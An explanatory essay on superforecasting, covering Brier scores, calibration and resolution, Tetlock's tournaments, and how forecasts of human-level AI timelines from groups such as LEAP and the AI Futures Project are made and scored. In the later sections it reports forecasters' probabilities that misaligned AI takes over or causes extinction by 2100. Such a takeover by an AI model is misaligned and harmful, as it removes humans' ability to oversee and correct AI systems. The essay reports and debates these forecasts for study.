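# Can superforecasting help answer questions about AI as it nears human-level capability?

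## Superforecasting and how its accuracy is measured

Superforecasting is the practice of answering precisely worded questions about the future with numerical probabilities, then scoring those probabilities against what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments, usually the top one or two percent. They earned their reputation mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics, such as elections, wars, treaties and interest rates. In recent years, research groups have also asked them about artificial intelligence, including when it will match skilled people across most non-physical work. Whether their methods give reliable answers about AI is disputed, and the dispute matters more now that AI systems are close to human level on many tasks.

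### Tetlock's tournaments

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. He began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts, and waited to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Most of the questions concerned events one, three or five years away, and specialists answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that draws on the same data. Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported that the specialists had done barely better than random guessing.

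That left open whether anybody could do better. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a contest in which rival teams estimated the probability of world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project. They recruited several thousand volunteers, gave them personality tests and training, identified the most accurate, and combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm. The project won both seasons of the contest. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, reports that the project beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%, and that from the summer of 2013 it was the only team IARPA still funded.

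Among thousands of forecasters, a few will have excellent records by luck alone. If the ranking was luck, the leaders should drop back towards the middle the following year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a recurring survey on AI, cites 2015 work by Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions. Tetlock attributes this more to habits than to inside information. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* lists these habits as thinking in probabilities, updating on new evidence and committing to a specific number where a pundit would stay vague.

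### From a question to a number

An invented case shows how the work goes. Will the prime minister of some parliamentary country leave office before 31 December?

Someone first has to write the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how a question is resolved. If the question is whether a prime minister will leave office, the criteria must say whether one who has resigned but stays on as caretaker counts as gone, and whose announcement settles it. This is slow work, and the questions people care about most tend to be hard to define this precisely. For example, "AI will transform the economy" becomes a forecasting question only when someone specifies how much, by when and according to whose statistics.

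The forecaster then looks for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and takes a base rate from it. Suppose prime ministers of this country left office in 12 of the last 50 calendar years, which gives a base rate of 24%. A narrower class, such as years with a minority government, might give 40% but from far fewer cases. There is no rule for deciding which class is right, so good forecasters often try several.

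The forecaster then adjusts for the details of this case. A coalition partner has threatened to walk out, so the forecaster raises the estimate from 24% to 35%. The increase is modest because coalition partners threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave.

Forecasters then need to keep updating the estimate, both when news arrives and when time passes without the event. If the risk is spread evenly over the year and the event hasn't happened by the end of August, a 35% chance for the full year falls to about 13% for the remaining four months (1 minus the cube root of 0.65).

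Finally, organisers pool the forecasts. If five forecasters give 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 60%, their mean is 37%. Pooling helps because each forecaster knows something the others do not, and some of their mistakes cancel. Organisers can give more weight to people with better records and to more recent forecasts, as *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm also pushed the pooled figure away from 50%. If several people each arrive at 70% from partly different evidence, all the evidence together probably supports a higher figure.

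### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04. Answering 50% to everything yields 0.25 every time. Scores are averaged over many questions. (An older version of the formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so scores from different publications are not always comparable.)

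The arithmetic also shows why pooling works. If the prime minister in the example leaves, the five forecasters score 0.414 on average, while their pooled 37% scores 0.397. If the prime minister stays, the figures are 0.154 and 0.137. In both cases the pooled forecast is better by 0.0176, which is the variance of the five forecasts. So a simple average always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree, though it can still score worse than the best of them.

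In practice, scores fall within a narrow range. In *Automated Oracle*, the newsletter writer accelxr gives scores of about 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Harford illustrates the superforecasters' level with a forecaster who gives a 68.9% chance to each event that happens and a 31.1% chance to each event that doesn't. He describes this as "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience".

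A Brier score combines two abilities, one of which is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* measured a crowd's calibration error, where zero is perfect, at 0.0043 with forecasts grouped by single percentage points and 0.0015 with five-point groups.

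But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives an example from sports. Every match without a draw has one winner and one loser, so giving each team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which team is more likely to win. These forecasts lack resolution, which means separating likely events from unlikely ones and is unrelated to resolution criteria.

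The two abilities can be separated exactly, at least when forecasts fall into groups that share a stated probability:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share across all events. Uncertainty is the share of all events that happened multiplied by the share that didn't, so it depends only on the questions.

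Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast 100 questions, of which 30 resolve yes. Anna forecasts 30% for every question, which requires knowing only the base rate. Her calibration error and resolution are both zero, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ben forecasts 90% for 20 questions, of which 18 resolve yes, and 15% for the other 80, of which 12 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his resolution of 0.09 improves his score to 0.12.

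Measuring a forecaster's accuracy takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly says 70% and the events happen 60% of the time. Over 20 questions, that means 12 events happen instead of the expected 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. It takes roughly 85 questions for a ten-point gap to reach two standard errors. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record on it, and trust in a forecast of it has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions.

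### A million resolved questions

The largest such record so far comes from a study that a team at Tel Aviv University (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead) published in the journal PNAS in October 2026. The team used 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money; Manifold, which has mostly run on play money; and Metaculus, where forecasters give probabilities without betting. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve domains, with horizons from hours to years. They come from open crowds, not selected superforecasters, so the study is more relevant to pooling forecasts than to individual talent.

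Overall the crowds were well calibrated. Events with a stated probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the study's abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report on the study. Accuracy improves as the date approaches, mainly because the crowd gets better at separating what will happen from what will not (resolution), while calibration stays about the same.

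The exceptions are military conflict, international relations and technology, where the platforms put probabilities too high, and elections, where they put them too low. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint, reports in its abstract that calibration persists across domains "despite systematic biases". The published abstract is more cautious, and describes over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas".

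Technology is one of those areas, and AI questions presumably fall mostly under it, but neither the abstract nor NEWSru.co.il gives a separate figure for AI. The technology result isn't enough to conclude that forecasters expect too much of AI, because the category can include anything from phone launches to rocket flights, and scored forecasts on AI benchmarks have often underestimated progress. The data also cover only ten years, so they cannot include a resolved question with a 25-year horizon.

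Decker's complaint about calibration also applies to the headline result, because a million questions answered Anna's way would have passed the calibration test. Decker therefore compared Brier scores and found that the markets consistently beat every alternative forecast in the comparison except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. The crowds therefore seem to have information beyond the base rate.

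### 2050 or 2027

Two forecasts from 2026 show how far apart careful people can be on AI.

The later date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for human-level AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

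The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047. These dates are conditional on more than half of LEAP's panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only by the late 2050s, though medians from separate questions may not combine this neatly. The forecast is also about when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. A footnote on the same page defines AGI differently. It requires the system to beat "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it doesn't mention cost.

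The earlier date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research.

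The two dates are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns a single occupation, and a company could reach it with a system it never sells. LEAP's covers every desk job in the economy and requires AI that is sold on the open market under a price cap. Both forecasts could come true, with AI research automated in 2027 and other desk jobs decades later.

Differences in definition do not explain most of the gap, though. Lifland and colleagues also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which they define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, but does not include LEAP's conditions about price and commercial release. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since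 AI progressed quickly in the half year between the two forecasts.

Part of this disagreement can first be scored at the end of 2027, when one outcome could be much stronger evidence than the other. One forecaster might give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and another might give it 2%. If it arrives by then, the second forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.96, and the outcome favours the first by 25 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the second by only about 2 to 1, so the disagreement will continue much as before.

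## The case that forecasting gets easier as human-level AI gets closer

A forecast about the end of 2027 can be checked soon, decades before one about 2050. On a hopeful view, this helps forecasters, who should be better able to predict when human-level AI will arrive as it gets closer. The argument's five premises come from different people.

1. Forecasters are more accurate over short horizons than over long ones, and the horizon for human-level AI is shrinking. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from Tetlock.
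2. Questions that resolve within months show forecasters their mistakes in time to correct them. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the next few years will show whose AI forecasts deserve trust.
3. Forecasters now have measured series for AI capability, computing power, cost and revenue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find real predictive signal in some of these inputs.
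4. AI makes forecasting labour cheap. Rosenberg holds this too, as does the blogger Scott Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).
5. The date may depend little on luck. If the facts that fix it already exist, better reasoning could improve the forecasts a lot. This extends an argument from another of Alexander's posts, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

All five lean to some degree on the assumption that the last stretch before human-level AI will resemble the stretch before it.

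### Accuracy and distance

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions had horizons of one to six months, according to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Open Philanthropy, which funded some of Tetlock's work. Superforecasters stayed accurate somewhat beyond that range. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at putting their forecast on the correct side of 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* similarly reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

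Forecasts are less accurate over longer horizons. In *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy reexamined the underlying scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase suggests.

Tetlock has since found some skill at much longer range. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. For comparison, the study also scored a no-change forecast, which gives every event a 0% chance, and a base-rate forecast, which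 gives every event the frequency later observed. The base-rate forecast is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

| Brier score (lower is better) | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
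| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasters' errors grew or stayed the same as they forecast further ahead, which fits the view that forecasting gets easier as an event gets closer. On questions about borders, their error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

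On the nuclear questions, the experts only matched the no-change forecast at five years, and the non-experts did slightly worse, because just one of the 42 country questions had resolved yes by then. At 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the no-change forecast. So a short horizon makes errors smaller, but it can also leave forecasters little room to improve on predicting no change.

This is weak evidence about AI. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every yes on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI isn't slow-moving, but the study does suggest that accuracy depends on how much changes between forecast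 and outcome, as well as on how many years pass.

The argument that short horizons make forecasting easier is also somewhat circular, because the horizon is short only if human-level AI is near, and that is in dispute. For someone who expects human-level AI in 2047, it is still two decades away.

Forecasters could avoid this by asking only whether human-level AI will arrive in the next 12 months, but that question was much easier in 1990. A forecaster who knows the true chance can expect a Brier score of about 0.01 if that chance is 1%, but no better than 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) if it is 30%. As human-level AI gets closer, there is less room for a predicted date to be far off, but the yes-or-no question about the coming year gets harder.

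The argument also depends on progress toward human-level AI having visible stages, like those in building a bridge. A bridge's opening date gets easier to forecast as the spans go up, but seismologists can date an earthquake hardly any better a month ahead than 30 years ahead.

Finally, a vague target causes more trouble as it gets closer. A commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* warns that loosely defined milestones become "markedly less useful as we get close to them". The forecaster Nuño Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that a colleague knew of at least five working definitions of human-level AI. If AI meets the loosest definition four years before the strictest, the gap hardly matters to a forecast of 2060, but it makes a forecast of "within two years" almost meaningless until someone picks a definition.

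### Questions that resolve every quarter

The first reason Sempere gives for expecting long-term forecasting to be hard is the lack of feedback. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and they can't do that many times when each round takes decades. LEAP is partly an attempt to speed this up. Its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), promises detailed, verifiable forecasts that let the organisers track "whose predictions prove most accurate".

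Forecasters can now get feedback very quickly. On 20 April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey that asked panelists, among other things, how long a software task the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR calls this length the model's time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a skilled human. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a new measurement for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so panelists had a first check on an eight-month forecast within three weeks.

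Rosenberg admits that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Feedback should fix this kind of bias, since forecasters who keep predicting too little progress can raise their estimates. His institute is also using LEAP to identify "top AI forecasters", which would be useful even if nobody else improved.

Quarterly feedback should reveal large calibration errors quickly, but small ones too late to help. Forecasting errors on AI questions are correlated, because one better training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. The usual formula for the effective number of independent questions is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the errors. With 40 questions a quarter and an invented but plausible r of 0.3, it gives about three. A ten-point calibration error takes roughly 85 independent questions to detect, so finding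 it would take around seven years, compared with about six months if all 40 questions were independent. A 30-point error needs only about nine independent questions, so it would show up within a year.

Feedback can also mislead forecasters. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to occur on average, and until it does, people who say 2% have worse records than people who say 0%. Even after 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, their total Brier scores barely differ, at 0.98 for those who said 2% and 1.00 for those who said 0%. For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Forecasters who say 0% to something that then happens receive an infinite penalty. A sudden jump in AI ability might be an event like this, and each quarter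 without one would give slightly better scores to the forecasters who had ruled it out.

### Series to extrapolate

Superforecasters like to start from a trend or a historical frequency, but in 2023 Sempere complained that AI still offered too few of these in usable form. The data he wanted included computing prices, model sizes, AI company valuations and benchmark performance. Some of these datasets existed, but nobody collected them systematically enough to support a regular supply of forecasting questions.

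Forecasters now have much more to work with. Besides METR's time horizons, LEAP has asked about the share of US work hours that involve generative AI (about 4.1% in November 2024) and global private investment in AI ($130 billion in 2024). Sarma and colleagues give reasons to expect some of the inputs to AI progress to be predictable. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware. Investment reflects the bets of people with money at stake. And scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held with some regularity.

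To get a date from a trend, forecasters have to decide what level of the series counts as human-level AI. They disagree about that level by large factors, but faster progress shrinks the resulting gap between their dates. Suppose one forecaster's threshold is 16 times higher than another's, which is four doublings. Their dates are eight years apart if the series doubles every two years, but only two years apart if it doubles every six months. This is probably the best reason to expect careful forecasters to converge, even if they disagree about theory.

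It works only if the series keeps measuring the right thing until it reaches the threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Financial figures can mislead too. Sempere gives the example of a company that raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays it back to them for chips and data centres, which makes it unclear what the company really paid for its computing power.

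### Eight dollars a forecast

Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

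*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another such system, notes that superforecasters are rare, while software can be deployed widely. Zhang, Tetlock and their co-authors built ForecastBench around 1,000 automatically generated questions, far more than a human panel would want to answer regularly.

The larger gain may come from asking linked questions. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 40% chance that some company automates most of its AI research by 2028. It gives human-level AI by 2030 a 60% chance if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance must be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. If the same system answers 15% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong. The gap between 60% and 10% also shows that automated research is a crux, a question whose answer would change the forecast a lot. Rosenberg points out that finding cruxes takes huge numbers of conditional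 forecasts, work that would bore people but not AI. He expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. At Alexander's price, a thousand linked questions would cost $8,000.

But consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, since a thousand answers can satisfy every rule of probability and still share one bad assumption about AI. The two systems' agreement on colds doesn't prove much either, because they may have used similar models and the same articles. And producing forecasts easily doesn't make outcomes arrive any sooner, so it doesn't speed up the feedback that would expose a shared error.

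Even Alexander doubted the two systems' answers when he asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at, but conceded that it looked bad to reject the first answer that challenged his own views. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a post by someone who forecasts for decision-makers, argues that faster, cheaper and more accurate forecasts will not by themselves be useful to those decision-makers. This objection is about how forecasts are used, so the hopeful view could still be right.

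### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Better forecasting can help only with the second kind. Studying a fair roulette wheel's history won't help anyone predict where the ball will land next. Whether there is oil under a particular field is already settled, and a better geologist can make a better estimate.

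Alexander was replying to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Reeves suspects that most of the remaining error is chance. Alexander answers that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch otherwise. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters did 0.13 better than answering 50%.

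AI forecasting might be even less like sport, with less of the uncertainty coming from chance. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI well enough could know whether scaling laws will hold and whether human-level AI is within easy reach, and someone who understood economics well enough could know whether cheap AI labour replaces human work or complements it. He suggests such a question might have "almost no aleatoric uncertainty". This is compatible with the view of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom he quotes elsewhere, that trained humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict about events like elections. The remaining uncertainty could come mostly from chance for elections and mostly from ignorance for AI dates.

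The argument is weaker for the date of human-level AI than for Alexander's example. How much computing power current methods need to reach that level may be a settled fact, like the oil. But the date also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, such as whether investors keep paying and whether governments step in. Alexander sets aside "boring exceptions" such as an asteroid strike, but it is harder to do that with a war over Taiwan or a law that halts large training runs.

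As human-level AI gets closer and ignorance shrinks, chance also makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. If luck with funding, chip supply and research ideas can move the arrival date by nine months either way, it could easily decide a question about the end of 2027 but would make almost no difference to one about 2050.

Forecasters also face a practical obstacle. If the only way to learn whether ten times more computing power is enough is to train the model, the uncertainty still comes from ignorance, but reasoning can't remove it in advance. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. On Alexander's view, this shows how much there is to gain from better reasoning. It could equally mean that the available data don't settle the question, however well anyone reasons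 about them.

### The last stretch

Horizons, feedback and trends are less useful for forecasting if the pace of change shifts just before human-level AI. The usual reason to expect a shift is that AI is starting to do AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which introduces a round of LEAP questions on this mechanism, reports that some experts believe it will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

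If AI progress became five times faster, a one-year forecast would have to cover as much change as a five-year forecast used to, even though the date would be closer. Tetlock saw expert accuracy in politics falling towards chance at roughly five years.

A sudden change might even hurt good forecasters more than bad ones. In the long-range study, the most accurate people tended to compound risk correctly, so that a 10% chance over five years becomes about 19% over ten if the risk stays constant. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this makes them more vulnerable when the underlying rate suddenly changes, and ask whether top forecasters are adapted to calm conditions. Sempere has a similar worry about the habit of assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think." The rule works well for questions that resolve in a few months, but someone who has absorbed it from hundreds of such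 questions may not notice when it stops being true.

Forecasters don't have to assume that the pace of progress will hold if they can detect when it changes sharply. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, with triggers set in advance. They would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems completed multi-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. The laboratories are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure.

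## The case that skill at forecasting does not carry over to AI

Those who hope superforecasting can help with AI assume that people who forecast elections and wars well will also forecast AI well. Scott Alexander supplied some of their arguments, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) he calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. He adds that some experts deny there is a problem. Those who see one disagree about its cause.

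### Expecting little change

Over a few months, most governments survive and most borders stay the same, so forecasters who learn to expect this do well in tournaments. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, which gives a four-year tournament a 92% chance (0.98 to the fourth power) of ending before it happens. The forecasters who rank highest will therefore usually not have been tested on a sudden change.

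The habit of giving upsets a low probability hurts accuracy more in a faster-moving field. On average, stating a probability other than the true chance worsens a Brier score by the square of the gap between them. Suppose political upsets have a true chance of 10% and most people say 25%. Someone who has learned to say 10% scores 0.0225 better per question than most people. If this person also says 10% about AI milestones with a true chance of 60%, while most people still say 25%, they score 0.1275 worse per question. Each AI question therefore cancels the lead from nearly six political ones.

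Sempere suspects the problem goes beyond tournaments. Technology has been comparatively stagnant, and forecasters may have adapted to that, as startups adapted to low interest rates.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave lower probabilities than subject experts did to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks. That fits a habit of favoring the status quo, but the superforecasters may simply have known less about language models.

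Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for LEAP, made similar errors even though he follows the field closely. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also overlooked that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Splitting the difference between two trends is reasonable when you can't tell which will continue, so Todd's first mistake may have been partly bad luck.

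By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If forecasters can drop the habit within a year, it isn't much of an obstacle. They may not even need to drop it, because "no change" can mean either that AI stays at its present level or that it keeps improving at its present rate. If a measure doubles every six months, its value a year from now will be the same under the first reading and four times as high under the second. A cautious forecaster who switched from the first reading to the second would have avoided many of the recent errors, but would still be wrong if the rate itself jumped.

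### Two groups with good records

Sempere helped found Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruited people with very strong records, a few of them superforecasters. In September 2022 the group pooled forecasts from 11 members and put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32% (Samotsvety, 2022). AGI here meant roughly AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. The group also gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100 if no catastrophe came first.

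The XPT's superforecasters, answering in the same year, were far more sceptical. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives their median for extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38%. The questions were not identical, and a takeover need not kill everyone, but differences in wording probably can't explain gaps this large.

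Sempere worries that the answer depends on which good forecasters are asked. Samotsvety found some of its members through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. To check how much this mattered, the group separately pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. They put the chance of an AI takeover at 14%, well below the full group's 25%. They put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, not far below the full group's 32%, and gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the full group did. Recruitment may therefore explain a good part of the group's concern about a takeover but little of its view on timing. However, five people is a small sample, and the group had discussed the same report on AI risk over several weekly meetings.

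The superforecasters in the XPT also forecast how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast spending on it would grow. Both are inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when somebody could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070, roughly nine times the probability they gave when asked directly. Apparently they expected the computing power to become available but doubted that it would be enough to produce transformative AI. That doubt is about how AI works, and a record of forecasting elections can't show whether it is correct.

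Harford recalls that Tetlock's research began with a puzzle about what "expert" could mean if experts disagreed so fundamentally. The same puzzle now applies to superforecasters. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Lohn reports that the sceptics put the chance at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%.

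A good forecasting record shows that a person weighs evidence sensibly when there is some. Two doctors with equally good records of diagnosis can still disagree about a disease that neither has seen, though they should start to agree as patients with it come in.

Superforecasters no longer seem as sceptical about AI as they were in 2022, and their forecasts on several questions are now close to those of experts. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and their median dates for AGI are three years apart.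 These outcomes are less extreme than extinction, however, and similar medians can hide wide disagreement within each group.

### Where a probability comes from

A more basic objection is that nobody has grounds for assigning a probability to some questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

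The most familiar way to justify a probability is with past frequencies. Car insurers use accident records, and choosing different records might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, but Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could still count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a very low risk that applies only to current technology.

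Forecasters can manage without past cases if they have a reliable theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of much larger ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't cover whether people could control such an AI.

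That leaves trusted judgement, where the forecaster offers a good record instead of an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with logarithmic scoring and about a trillion with Brier scores.

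Those figures are too pessimistic, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same ones, so most of the luck cancels out. The same calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions under either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%. An automated benchmark could include that many. But a forecaster who passed it would only have shown skill at predicting rare events that do sometimes happen, such as freak storms and sudden bankruptcies. Narayanan and Kapoor make the point that if a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing for it.

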